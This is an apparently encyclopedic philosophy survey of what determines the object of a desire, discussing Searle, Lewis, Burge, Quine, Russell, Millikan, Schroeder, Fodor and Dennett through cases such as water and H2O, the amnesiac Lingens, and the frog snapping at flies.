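Nora says yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?" Searle argues that her answers don't settle the aspect, because they don't determine what she means by the two words. He insists that his point is about what makes it true that she wants one and not the other, not about how we find out what she wants.

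Searle's point limits behavioural tests less than it may seem to. He thinks an observer will always have to infer from Nora's behaviour the aspect under which she desires something, but observers have to rely on inference whenever they attribute a desire to anybody.

### What somebody ignorant of chemistry would do

The second premise is plausible if "behaviour" means only going to the tap and drinking, but less plausible if it includes what Nora would do given various beliefs. Suppose she finds two sealed bottles, one labelled "water" and the other "H2O", and takes H2O to be a cleaning fluid. If she wants water, she will open the first bottle. Someone with the same beliefs who wanted H2O would open the second. The bottles contain the same liquid, but the two desires lead to different actions because Nora believes she can get water without getting H2O.

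This test relies on Nora reading the labels, but a partial version needs no words. A chemist burns hydrogen in front of her, collects the droplets in a glass and sets it beside a glass of tap water. If she doesn't realise that the droplets are water, she will choose the tap water if she wants water, and the droplets if she wants whatever the burning gas produces. But thinking of something as what the burning gas produces is not quite thinking of it as H2O, which takes some chemical theory, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that she had the theory without using words or symbols. So for a subject who doesn't know that water is H2O, a separating case exists, but it will nearly always involve language.

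A chemist is harder to test, since she knows that whatever gets her water gets her H2O. As long as she believes this, her choices can't show which of the two she wants. But if she became convinced that chemists were wrong and that tap water was not H2O, she would go to the tap if she wanted water and to the laboratory if she wanted H2O.

On Stalnaker's definition, the chemist desires whatever her actions would tend to bring about if all her beliefs were true, but they could not all be true. As with the Weather Watchers, the standard theory of conditionals makes any statement with an impossible "if" clause true, so the definition implies that she wants everything. Her behaviour could therefore separate the two desires even though this definition, the best-known version of the action-based theory, could not if read literally.

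Searle replies that beliefs have aspects too. When we say that Nora thinks the second bottle contains H2O and not water, we have already assumed what she means by the words. Perhaps she uses "water" to mean what chemists mean by "H2O". But then she should be able to say something about what it is made of, and she can't. An interpreter who says she has forgotten has to explain why she also looks blank when somebody mentions hydrogen. As with Maya's supposed misreading of the timetable, each reinterpretation has consequences that a tester can check. The only rival interpretations that survive are those that somebody has constructed to compensate for every possible answer, and for these Searle relies on W. V. Quine's argument about rabbits.

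### Whether consciousness settles the aspect

Searle imagines a brain scanner that shows the same pattern in everyone who wants water. He allows that someone could infer the desire from the scan if a reliable law connected the two. He then imagines people who have the pattern and seek water but can never become aware of wanting it. These people look like a counterexample to his principle. Searle replies that their brain state is still of a kind that can cause the conscious desire, but something blocks it. He thinks that without supposing this, we would have no reason to call the pattern a desire for water.

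In *Representation and aspectual shape*, Shani (2009) objects that none of this explains how a conscious thought comes to have an aspect. When Nora consciously thinks "I'd love some water", the word "water" or an image of a glass may go through her mind. We can ask what makes that a thought of water as water, just as we asked about the words she spoke aloud. Searle appeals to the fact that people plainly experience things under aspects. Shani agrees that they do, but thinks this doesn't explain how.

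In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore read Searle as picking consciousness because he can think of nothing else that would distinguish real mental content from the imitation. They remark that he gives no reason why the distinguishing feature should not be "relative humidity or time of day instead".

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that the principle has a clear and plausible form. If it requires only that *some* state with the same content could be conscious, nearly everybody can accept it. For example, a linguist consciously thinks about grammatical rules that, on many theories, other speakers follow unconsciously. The principle is doubtful if it requires that the *very same* state could have been conscious, because becoming conscious changes what a state does. When a word is on the tip of somebody's tongue, her guesses have the right first letter and number of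 syllables more often than by chance. Once the word comes to her, she says it without guessing. Fodor and Lepore hold that a state's causes and effects help determine what kind of mental state it is, so the conscious state may be a different one.

These objections leave the last step of Searle's argument with little support, though they don't show that consciousness is irrelevant to what Nora wants. To represent a thing under an aspect is to represent it as having certain properties and not others. Shani, by contrast with Searle, thinks that only a theory based on action can explain how creatures do this, including creatures too simple to be conscious. If Shani is right, what a creature is ready to do with a thing bears on the aspect much more directly than Searle allows.

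### States of affairs that cannot come apart

The first premise is also open to dispute. Some philosophers identify the object of a desire with the set of possible worlds in which the person gets what she wants. Two descriptions that are true in the same worlds then pick out the same object. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, reports an argument of Stalnaker's for this coarse notion of content. The argument is that a rational agent considers various possible futures, and the function of desire is to divide them into those to seek and those to avoid. If two descriptions are true in exactly the same futures, they explain the agent's actions equally well, so we should count their objects as the same.

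Some pairs do seem to be one desire described twice. An example is wanting tea and wanting both to have tea and for it to be either raining or not raining. Nobody who understood both descriptions could think she had satisfied one and not the other, so no case could separate them unless she was confused about the words.

Other equivalences are easy to miss. Tom is edging a triangular flower bed on level ground with three straight planks, and he may want equal sides or equal angles. A flat triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but Tom never learned this. He cuts the planks to the same length, lays them out and checks the corners with a slightly bent protractor, which reads 58, 60 and 62 degrees. If he wanted equal sides, he can start planting, but if he wanted equal angles, he will try to shift the planks. The two desires therefore lead to different actions in this case,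 and Tom doesn't have to say which one he has.

A defender of coarse content can redescribe Tom's two possible desires as a desire that the planks match when he lays them side by side and a desire that the protractor give three equal readings. If the protractor were faulty, one desire could be satisfied without the other, so they correspond to different sets of worlds. The bottles allow a similar treatment, because the liquid that people call "H2O" might have been bleach. This works better for the bottles than for the flower bed, because Nora's mistake was about what a label stood for. Tom would throw the protractor away if he found out that it was bent, which suggests that he never wanted a particular reading on it.

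Lewis admits that he doesn't know how to treat ignorance of this kind. By the standard he uses, believing that 2 + 2 = 4 is the same as believing that 123 + 456 = 579, because both hold in every world. But he knows that people can be sure of the first and unsure of the second. He suggests that readers take him to be describing imaginary, perfectly rational creatures. The coarse notion leaves nothing out for such creatures, since they would see at once that Tom's two aims are the same.

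For ordinary people, tests are more useful where the coarse view is less plausible. If someone could fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent, it seems wrong to say she has one desire, and a test can use what she has missed to tell the desires apart. Such a test won't work when nobody could miss the equivalence, but then we also lose little by counting one desire.

### Wanting to be safe oneself

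Somebody who wants to be safe will usually also do whatever keeps the person with her name safe, because she is that person. But if she doesn't know who she is, wanting to be safe and wanting that person to be safe can lead her to act differently. Lewis takes an example from John Perry, in which Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, without realising that the biography is about him or that he is in that library.

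In Lewis's development of the story, Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is in the library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up. Let's add that he knows the man at Stanford is called Rudolf Lingens, and that he thinks there is only a 10% chance that he himself is at Stanford. If he wants to get out, he should go up, which has a 90% chance of working. If all he wants is that Rudolf Lingens should get out, he should go down. Going down helps Lingens if he is Lingens, and if he isn't, nothing he does on the stairs will affect Lingens. The two desires therefore call for walking in opposite directions, and the test doesn't require him to speak.

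Lewis concludes from such cases that sets of worlds are too coarse. In a world where both amnesiacs go down, one gets out and the other stays lost. Lingens wants to be the one who gets out, so we can't describe his desire just by saying which worlds he wants. Lewis also imagines two gods who know everything about their world and want exactly that world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would have a new desire but still want the same world.

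Lewis's remedy is to make the object of a desire a property the subject wants to have, such as being safe. He treats a property as a set of possible individuals. Decision theory needs very little change, because it now assigns probabilities and values to individuals within worlds instead of to the worlds themselves.

The distinction doesn't depend on having a word for "I". Lewis discusses Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof because a dog is chasing it. In some possible worlds, one such cat reaches the roof and the dog catches another, similar cat. The cat plainly wants to be the one on the roof. In principle, we could test this by letting it see another cat already safe on the roof. If it only wanted there to be a cat on the roof, it could stop running.

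### Same dispositions, different surroundings

In *Other Bodies* (1982), Tyler Burge discusses two people whose desires seem to differ although their dispositions are the same. He builds on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a compound Putnam calls XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water".

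Adam lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. Each says "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", and they have the same experiences and make the same movements. According to Burge, Adam hopes that there is water nearby, while his double hopes that there is "twater", a word we have to invent for the other liquid. (The doubles can't be exact physical copies, since people are full of water, but Burge notes that aluminium would serve just as well.)

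Burge thinks the two men have different thoughts, rather than one thought about two different liquids, because "water" in a report of Adam's hope tells us how Adam thinks of the liquid. If we replaced it with "H2O", or with "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the Earth", the report might no longer be true. Burge treats the case of a man who thinks that the apple before him is wholesome differently. If a similar apple that was rotten inside had been there instead, the man would have had the same thought about a different apple.

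No separating case can exist for Adam and his double, because they have the same dispositions by stipulation. They will respond in the same way to anything that looks and sounds the same to both of them, and they will answer questions in the same words. But a tester who knows which planet each man grew up on can find out what his desire is for by analysing a sample of that planet's water, without an experiment on either man.

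How much this matters for the action-based theory depends on how we describe dispositions. Burge describes them without mentioning the men's surroundings. If we may include the surroundings, Adam is disposed to do what gets him water, and his double is disposed to do what gets him twater. A theory that identifies desires by what a person's actions would bring about can therefore distinguish the two men, even though no test of the men alone could.

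Lewis would dispute that Adam and his double want different things in any sense that matters to psychology. He thinks we assign objects to beliefs and desires mainly to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. If the meaning of "elm" depends on which trees grow nearby, he concludes, then the meaning of a sentence about elms is a poor guide to the belief it expresses. By the same reasoning, Adam and his double have the same desire and just live in different places. Lewis's notion of desire is better for predicting that both men will walk to the tap. But if somebody hands Adam a glass of XYZ, it is more natural to say, as Burge's notion implies, that he hasn't got what he hoped for.

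### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". The same question arises about desires. If a child wants a rabbit, nobody can give her one without also giving her undetached rabbit parts, or the reverse. A test can't exploit her ignorance, as it could with H2O, because she could hardly believe that she had received one without the other.

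Only speech can separate a desire for a rabbit from a desire for its parts, and only if we hold fixed what the speaker means by words such as "same" and "one". If we point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask a speaker whether this is the same one as that, she says yes, which is true of the rabbit and false of the parts. But an interpreter who thinks she means the parts can take "same" to mean "belonging to the same animal". If she says that she wants only one, he can take "one" to mean "the parts of one animal". Quine argued that an interpreter can go on making such adjustments for ever and still fit everything a speaker would say.

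Searle accepts that Quine's argument applies to a zombie, meaning a creature that behaves like a person but isn't conscious. Suppose we build a zombie that seeks water and program it to announce that it wants water but not H2O. Searle says nothing would make its words mean what ours do. He infers that the zombie doesn't really want anything, either as water or as H2O. He thinks conscious people do have such wants, because we know that we mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. But Shani's objection applies here too, since Searle doesn't explain what makes our thoughts immune to Quine's adjustments.

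On the coarse view, wanting a rabbit and wanting undetached rabbit parts are the same desire, because the child gets a rabbit in exactly the worlds in which she gets undetached rabbit parts. An interpreter who insists that she wants the parts is reporting that desire clumsily. Anyone who thinks there are two possible desires here needs a reason other than behaviour for saying that she wants a rabbit. An obvious candidate is Lewis's presumption that people want fairly natural things, together with the fact that the rival interpretation has to reinterpret so many other words. Others conclude that there is no further fact about which of the two she wants.

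### When dispositions are finer than words

A person's dispositions can also draw distinctions that her words do not. Millie said that she wanted to drink some milk, and then left the spoiled milk in the fridge. Grant and Phillips-Brown turn the case into an argument:

1. If Millie has a desire that any milk would satisfy, she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk.
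2. She believes that drinking the spoiled milk would have this result, and she is not disposed to drink it.
3. So she has no desire that any milk would satisfy.
4. But it is true that she wants to drink milk.
5. So the words after "wants to" don't always specify what would satisfy the desire.

Defenders of the other desires hypothesis would deny the second premise, since they think a competing desire is holding Millie back. To answer them, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants somebody to plant a tree in her garden today to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She thinks the only trees available are bonsais. If a friend offered to plant one, free of charge and out of everyone's way, Trina wouldn't mind either way. She has no competing desire that could hold her back, yet she does nothing to get a bonsai.

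Others might object to the fourth premise by saying that Millie spoke loosely and really wants only fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with two people at a party in London who say that they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits, and if somebody points this out, she has to take back what she said. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and has nothing to take back. Millie is like Yannick, because she can agree that she wants fresh milk and still stand by what she said.

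Delia Graff Fara had already argued that reports of desires often leave out part of the content. For example, Fiona says she wants to catch a fish, but a tiny minnow wouldn't give her what she wants. David Braun defended the usual view, on which the words of the report do state what would satisfy the desire. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, sets out two replies that Braun makes, using an example in which Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living-room floor, and his mother gives him one that hangs on the wall.

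Braun first replies that Jamie says something false and thereby conveys something true, like a teacher who tells her class that she wants everyone to be on time. Braun suggests that "everyone", taken literally, covers every human being in the universe. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that the teacher, if challenged, would have to admit that she doesn't want *everyone* to come, whereas Millie would not have to admit anything. Farokhi Kakesh agrees that the cases differ, since Jamie's remark is imprecise but not false.

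In his second reply, Braun holds that Jamie has two desires, one for a Persian rug and one for a Persian rug in his living room. The gift satisfies the first, although Jamie himself remains dissatisfied. Farokhi Kakesh objects that feelings are a poor guide to whether a desire is satisfied. A fan's desire for her team to win the cup is satisfied if the team wins, even if she never hears the result, and a blindfolded man who enjoys a perfect imitation of chocolate cake has not got the chocolate cake he wanted. Farokhi Kakesh still defends the usual view, and attributes the puzzle to an ambiguity in the report of what Jamie wants.

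Jamie's dispositions are better evidence than his feelings. If he had a separate desire that any Persian rug would satisfy, he should be at least somewhat disposed to pick up a free wall-hanging. Braun could answer that Jamie wants a Persian rug only because he can't have one in his living room without having one at all. That instrumental desire gives him no reason to take a rug that won't serve the purpose. This answer seems fair, but it means giving up the principle that people are disposed to satisfy their desires by any means they believe will work.

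Grant and Phillips-Brown keep that principle but reject the simpler one, that anybody who wants *p* is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring *p* about. They say many philosophers, including Stalnaker, accept something like the simpler principle. Action-based theorists can adapt by using a person's dispositions, rather than the sentence used to describe her desire, to identify what she wants. A tester would then treat Millie's remark as a first approximation and offer her goat's milk, long-life milk, and milk a day past its date but not sour. If she drinks the last of these, the date on the carton doesn't matter to her, although she would probably have said she wanted "fresh milk".

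## What might fix the object of a desire besides behaviour

A frog will flick out its tongue and swallow a passing fly. It will do the same to a moving lead pellet and to most other small dark things that move. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who recorded signals from frogs' eyes in the 1950s, wrote that a frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves. Philosophers have mostly asked what the signal in the frog's brain stands for, but we can also ask whether the frog wants flies, food, or just small dark moving things.

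The method that separated Maya's two desires works badly on frogs. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet may want small dark moving things, or it may want food and mistake the pellet for it. We could tell Maya that the passenger had changed his bus and see what she did, but we can't tell a frog that the pellet is lead. Real frogs and toads do learn a little, and a toad may leave bees alone after one has stung it. But if our frog never learns and always snaps, its behaviour fits all three desires, as long as we credit it with suitable beliefs.

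The frog is a good test case because it has no words or plans to complicate the question, though some readers will reasonably doubt that such a simple animal wants anything. If something other than behaviour fixes what a desire is for, we should be able to say what it is and apply it to the frog.

### Sensible desires for natural kinds of things

Lewis proved that many absurd interpretations fit a person's behaviour, and he proposed to exclude them with presumptions about what people want. On his proposal, we should prefer an interpretation that makes the person's attitudes reasonable for somebody who has lived her life. This includes crediting her with mistakes if her circumstances were misleading. We should also prefer natural properties, which make things resemble one another and matter to what things cause.

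In one of Lewis's examples, a woman who looks both ways before crossing the road may want to live long, or she may want to live long unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If she knows that she was born on a Tuesday, both desires call for the same caution. Lewis's presumptions favour the plain desire, but they can be wrong, because people can have contrived aims. He discusses "quaddition", Saul Kripke's invented operation, which matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 for large ones. Somebody could decide to quadd to tease philosophers, but that would take a deliberate effort, whereas a pupil who has simply learned her sums intends to add.

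The two presumptions seem to favour different answers about what the frog wants. Naturalness favours flies, because they have far more in common with one another than small dark moving things do. Reasonableness favours food, which is a mixed collection but is what a hungry animal would most sensibly want. On either answer, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

Philosophers disagree about how much naturalness matters in Lewis's theory. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, makes it central, reading Lewis as holding that the right interpretation of a person's language is the one that comes closest to making her whole theory of the world true, using only fairly natural properties. Stalnaker doubts that this account can be extended from words to thoughts without assuming that thoughts are like sentences, which Lewis did not want to assume. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian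 Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held this view and worked it out only to answer Hilary Putnam on Putnam's own terms.

Schwarz also thinks that naturalness does little to settle what people want. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. She might want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup will get her one. Naturalness can't rule this out, because mud is hardly less natural than soup. Ruling it out takes a separate presumption that people have no basic craving for mud. Mary might instead want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. That desire is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so the presumption against unusual desires may rule it out too, without appealing to naturalness. Elliott also treats naturalness as one factor among several and thinks that commentators have made too much of it.

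A critic could say that these presumptions describe us and not the frog, since our finding it odd to want to swallow pellets shouldn't affect what a frog wants. Elliott's account of Lewis suggests a reply. We use contents to keep track of inner states and their causes and effects, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Several number scales do this equally well, so we have to choose a unit and a zero point, and the presumptions help us choose contents in a similar way. The comparison is helpful, but it concedes that choosing between contents is like choosing between 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, where neither is more correct, and most of us think that Mary really does want soup and not mud.

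In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Robert Williams (2021) develops Lewis's idea in a way that relies less on presumption. He begins with perceptions and intentions to move, which he thinks get their contents from what parts of the body are for. A metal strip in a thermostat represents a range of temperatures because its job is to bend at those temperatures. Eyes and hands work similarly. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does.

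Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally, an ancestor of ours who has no language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. If we said that she believed there was a lump of mud in front of her and wanted to eat mud, her action would still suit her aims. But she sees something red and round, which gives her no reason to believe that it is mud. Interpreting her as seeing a tomato and wanting to eat it makes her out to be more rational.

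The frog's perceptions presumably represent something small, dark and moving. They give it good reason to believe that such a thing is there, but don't settle whether it wants the thing as food or for its own sake. To settle that, we would need to know what it is reasonable for a frog to want. Williams says that we have no ready account of rationality for minds very different from ours. He is writing about aliens, but frogs' minds may be different enough for the same point to apply.

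### What ends the search

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell wanted to find an animal's desires without assuming anything about its mind. He observed that a hungry animal is restless, goes where food is often found, eats, and then lies down. He called such a series of movements a "behaviour-cycle". It tends to cause a certain result and, unless interrupted, continues until that result comes about, usually followed by a period of rest. For Russell, that result is the cycle's purpose, and the animal desires it while the cycle lasts.

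Russell thought the same account applied to people and explained why we are often wrong about our own desires. In his example, people who hate wrongdoers say they want punishment to reform them. But the criminal law has always been harsher than reform would require, so Russell concluded that the real impulse was to inflict pain. On his view, a desire is conscious when it is accompanied by a true belief about what would end it, and our beliefs about what would end a desire can easily be false.

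The frog snaps until it is full. If filling up on pellets would stop it just as well as filling up on flies, then by Russell's definition the frog wants a full stomach, whether of pellets or flies.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to accounts like Russell's, on which a desire is for whatever ends the search it causes. Suppose someone wants an apple, but a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite. The punch ended the search, so on Russell's account he wanted the punch. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, explains the mistake by distinguishing the fulfilment of a desire, which only requires getting its object, from the person's satisfaction. As Wittgenstein pointed out, we can say "I wished for an apple, but a pear has satisfied me", which would make no sense if Russell were right.

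Russell's definition handles the punch better than Wittgenstein's joke suggests, because it requires that the movements *tend* to cause the result. Walking to the fruit bowl tends to lead to eating an apple and hardly ever to a punch. But this requirement doesn't help with the pear if the bowl contains both fruits, or with one of Baumann's examples, in which one person hurries into a bank to get out of a storm and another to avoid a talkative neighbour. Getting inside ends both searches, so Baumann says we also have to consider what set each search off to tell the desires apart.

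The philosopher Jamie Whyte repaired the account in 1991 by adding learning. In his version, as described in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006), the object of a basic desire is the outcome that both removes the desire and makes the person more likely to repeat what led to it. A glass of sour milk can end hunger, but it doesn't make people more likely to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry, so it is not the object of hunger. The same is true of a punch that ends hunger.

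Whyte saw that this was still not enough. Somebody who wants real cherries may be unable to tell them from imitations. The imitations would then remove her desire and bring her back to the same stall, although she never got what she wanted. So Whyte required the outcome to keep having these effects however much her perception improved. Imitations fail this requirement because they would stop having these effects if she could taste the difference.

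Our frog doesn't learn, so it has no basic desires by Whyte's standard. A frog that did learn could want food, if pellets would lose their appeal once it could tell them from flies. But sharper senses might also make it fussy about which species of fly it ate, and that would seem to be a new desire rather than evidence about the old one. So we need to improve its senses only in the relevant ways. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't decide which changes count as improvements without already assuming something about what the creature wants.

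Many desires can't fit this pattern. A woman who wants an undertaker to cremate her, for example, will be dead when it happens, so she can't feel satisfied or learn from it. Whyte proposed starting with basic desires and using their objects to work out what certain beliefs are about, since a true belief makes the actions it guides succeed. Those beliefs would then be used to work out the objects of the remaining desires.

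Chandler found a simple difficulty with this. Suppose we know that Nora wants tea, and we ask what she believes when she opens the left-hand cupboard. On Whyte's account, the belief is true under whatever condition would make it lead to success with *every* desire it combines with. If it also combines with her desire to leave her best tea to her niece, we can't say what the belief is about until we know the object of that desire. If it combines only with her desire for tea, we can say what it is about, but we can't use it to find the objects of other desires. A defender could try to avoid this problem of order by keeping the basic desires fixed and working out all the remaining beliefs and desires at once, but would still have to show that only one solution remained.

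Another of Chandler's doubts applies to Tom and his dishwasher. On the view that the object of a desire is whatever would be sure to result if the person's beliefs were true, Tom wants to wake the cat.

### What the desire evolved to do

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau think that desires, like hearts, have functions that depend on their history. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a noise, because pumping kept our ancestors alive and so explains why we have hearts. On their view, the object of a desire is the result that the desire has the function of bringing about.

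Frogs that snapped left more descendants because snapping got them food. Millikan therefore takes the frog's state to concern food, and she counts a snap at a pellet as a failure, even though nothing in the frog's present behaviour marks it as one. Karen Neander disagreed. She argued that the job of the frog's visual system is to detect small, dark, moving things, so the system is working properly when it responds to a pellet.

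Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle the matter, because in a pond where almost every small dark moving thing is a fly, the same frogs survive whichever way we describe what they catch. Defenders of the theory can answer that nourishment explains why ancestral frogs survived, while size, colour and movement explain how they found it. Frogs that caught small dark things with no nourishment in them would have starved, and frogs that somehow found nourishment in pale, motionless things would have done well. If that is right, Millikan and Neander may each be right about a different part of the frog. Results seem more relevant than triggers to what a desire is for, which favours food as the object.

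The same reasoning might suggest that the frog wants offspring, since food helped frogs survive and survival helped them breed. One answer is that thirst and the fear of herons also helped frogs breed, but hunger in particular helped by getting them food.

The objects of human desires are harder to explain by function. Williams gives the example of Harry, who wants world peace but has too little influence to bring it about. Nothing is wrong with Harry, so it is hard to maintain that his desire has failed to do its job as a faulty heart does. Millikan's good reply is that a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, for example, and most of them are not defective. But world peace has never come about, so it can't be an effect that helped earlier desires of this kind to survive. Millikan holds that a mechanism for forming new desires can give each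 of them a function of its own, just as a photocopier can have the job of copying a page written after the machine was made. That seems right for the photocopier, because the page determines what the copy should look like, but we still need to know what determines what Harry's desire is for.

The theory also makes desires depend on history, which many people find hard to accept. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of our frog (Davidson told a similar story about a copy of himself). The copy snaps at flies and grows fat on them, but it has no ancestors, so according to the theory nothing in it has a function of this kind and it wants nothing. Papineau replies that he is describing what desires actually are, the way chemists discovered what water is, and that our reactions to imaginary cases are not evidence against him.

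### What drives learning

An animal's own past might also fix the object of its desires. Fred Dretske held that an animal's desires determine which outcomes make it learn. Timothy Schroeder went further and identified desires with this role in reward-based learning.

Pober describes how such learning works in the version that Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly. The brain continually estimates how much reward is about to arrive and how much is arriving now, and subtracts the expected amount from the received amount. If it expected 2 units from an outcome and received 5, the difference is +3, and the brain raises the value it has stored for that outcome. The animal then becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If the brain expected 2 and received none, the difference is −2, the stored value falls, and the animal becomes less likely to repeat what it did.

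Since our frog never learns, it wants nothing on this theory either. If we suppose that it can learn, we can ask which events produce a positive signal. If the signal comes when something small touches the tongue, the frog seems to want to catch small things. If it comes only when nutrients reach the gut, the frog seems to want food. In time, the two frogs would behave differently, because the one whose signal depends on nutrients would lose interest in pellets. But somebody recording from the brain could tell them apart before their behaviour changed.

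On this theory, a desire can exist without being active. Schroeder compares it to a light bulb with a switch. The wiring is there even when the light is off, and a representation of the desired thing flips the switch. The theory allows the Weather Watchers to have desires, since creatures that can't move might still learn. Representing snow would activate Wendy's desire, and representing rain would activate Walt's.

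The view that a desire consists in being set up to treat something as a reward when it arrives faces a good objection about timing. Pober imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries them at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. On this view, Marge wanted frog legs before her first bite, even though the thought of them disgusted her. Pober suggests instead identifying a desire with what the reward system *expects* to be rewarding.

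Arpaly and Schroeder's theory and Pober's revision of it also disagree about addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder think that an addict's brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than it receives. On their theory, this is an error about the drug and not a stronger desire for it, so her drug-taking may not reflect what she ultimately wants. On Pober's revision, the inflated prediction is part of what she wants. Her behaviour and brain signals are the same on both accounts, so more data of either kind won't tell us which is right. Neuroscientists have also questioned whether the brain circuits that Schroeder singles out compute reward.

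Even if we accept the theory, it identifies the object of a desire only as far as we can say what the relevant representation stands for. A brain signal might respond to a pattern of activity that both flies and pellets cause. To decide whether the pattern represents flies, we need an account of representation, and the frog was supposed to be a test case for those accounts.

### What would please

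Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, and Carolyn Morillo both hold pleasure-based theories of desire. Nobody knows whether frogs feel pleasure. If our frog does, and it enjoys anything that feels like a mouthful of fly, then on their theories what it wants depends on how things seem to it when it swallows. If the pellet seems to be food, the frog's pleasure is evidence that it wants food, but if the pellet seems to be only something small in its mouth, the pleasure is evidence that it wants only that.

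Baumann raises a difficulty for the idea that Russell might have identified desires with feelings of pleasure. Wanting candidate A to win an election is different from wanting candidate B to lose, but the pleasure on election night may be exactly the same. Strawson can reply that this pleasure doesn't have to distinguish the two desires by itself. If a third candidate wins, a voter who wanted A to win will be disappointed and a voter who only wanted B to lose will be pleased. So pleasure can reveal the difference, but only in the sort of case where behaviour would reveal it too if the voters could act.

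As with reward, the theory assumes that things can seem one way rather than another to a creature. Strawson thinks consciousness explains this, but his claim has the same problems as Searle's argument about water and H2O.

Morillo's reasons are partly scientific. Activity in the brain's dopamine system accompanies pleasure and also helps to cause action, so she identified desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine. Later evidence counts against the second identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites findings that rats without a working dopamine system still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs produce pleasure without acting on that system. These findings would count against Strawson only if he also located pleasure in the dopamine system.

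Pleasure can also be one source of evidence among others. Williams (2023), in *Affect, Desire and Interpretation*, adds positive and negative feelings to the facts that an interpretation has to make sense of. He mainly aims to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires, which is difficult to do from behaviour alone.

### A representation with a meaning of its own

On Fodor's two-part view, the frog wants flies if a representation that means *fly* plays the role of a desire in its brain. This leaves the question of what gives the representation that meaning.

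Fodor proposed that one of the links between a representation and its causes is more basic than the others. Flies make a person think "fly", and so do raisins in poor light, but only because flies do. If flies had never brought the word to mind, raisins wouldn't either, whereas flies would still do so if raisins stopped. So the word means *fly*, and applying it to a raisin is a mistake.

Applied to the frog, this rule seems to favour small dark moving things over flies as what the frog represents. The frog can pick out flies only by how they look, so if small dark moving things stopped making it snap, flies would stop too. But if all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them and still snap at pellets. The frog therefore makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Many people think this is the wrong answer, because pellets do the frog no good, though it is hard to say why a representation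 in the frog's head should be about what is good for it.

Pautz makes a more general complaint against Williams, who also holds that people's beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner language. Suppose that the inner words for red and green swap places throughout your brain for ten seconds, while your experiences and everything you are disposed to say and do stay the same. If beliefs depend on what the inner words mean, you may have spent those ten seconds with wildly false beliefs about the colours of grass and tomatoes. Pautz finds that incredible, and we can invent a similar case about desires. If the inner words for tea and coffee swapped places in Nora's head for ten seconds while she went on happily making tea, few people would conclude that she had wanted coffee during that time.

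Fodor may avoid this result. If the words have swapped throughout the system, tea now triggers the word that coffee used to trigger, so by his rule their meanings have swapped too. On this view, Nora has wanted tea all along and now uses a different inner word for it. The example is a bigger problem for theories on which an inner word keeps its old meaning for a while, for instance because its meaning depends on its history.

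Pautz also imagines an early human whose twin has the same experiences and dispositions, but whose brain is a network that can't be divided into a separate state for each belief or desire. On a theory that requires separate states, the twin has no desires, although he reaches for tomatoes as eagerly as the other man does. According to Elliott, Lewis thought it plausible that the brain contains representations of particular beliefs and desires, but regarded this as a guess about neurology that should not be part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire".

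### No further fact

All these proposals assume that the question of what a desire is for has an answer. Quine thought that some questions of this kind have none. On his view, if two translations of somebody's language both fit everything she is disposed to say, no further fact, including any physical fact about her, makes one of them correct. If the same is true of desires, we can choose either of two interpretations that fit equally well.

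Dennett reached a similar conclusion by considering a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain state and releases a drink. If somebody inserts a metal disc of the right size and weight, it enters the same state by mistake. Suppose the owner then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a US quarter. The machine accepts the local coins without any change to its inner workings. Dennett asks whether it is now making repeated mistakes or correctly detecting quarter-balboas.

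Dennett thinks the machine's job depends on what people use it for. Once somebody has chosen it for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, accepting them is its job, and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake. For some time during the move to Panama, there may be no definite answer about which job it has. Dennett thinks the same account applies to our own desires, though people who accept it for a machine usually want to say that their desires are different. In his view, evolution gave our inner states their jobs in much the same way as the owner gives the machine its job, and there is no deeper fact about meaning in either case.

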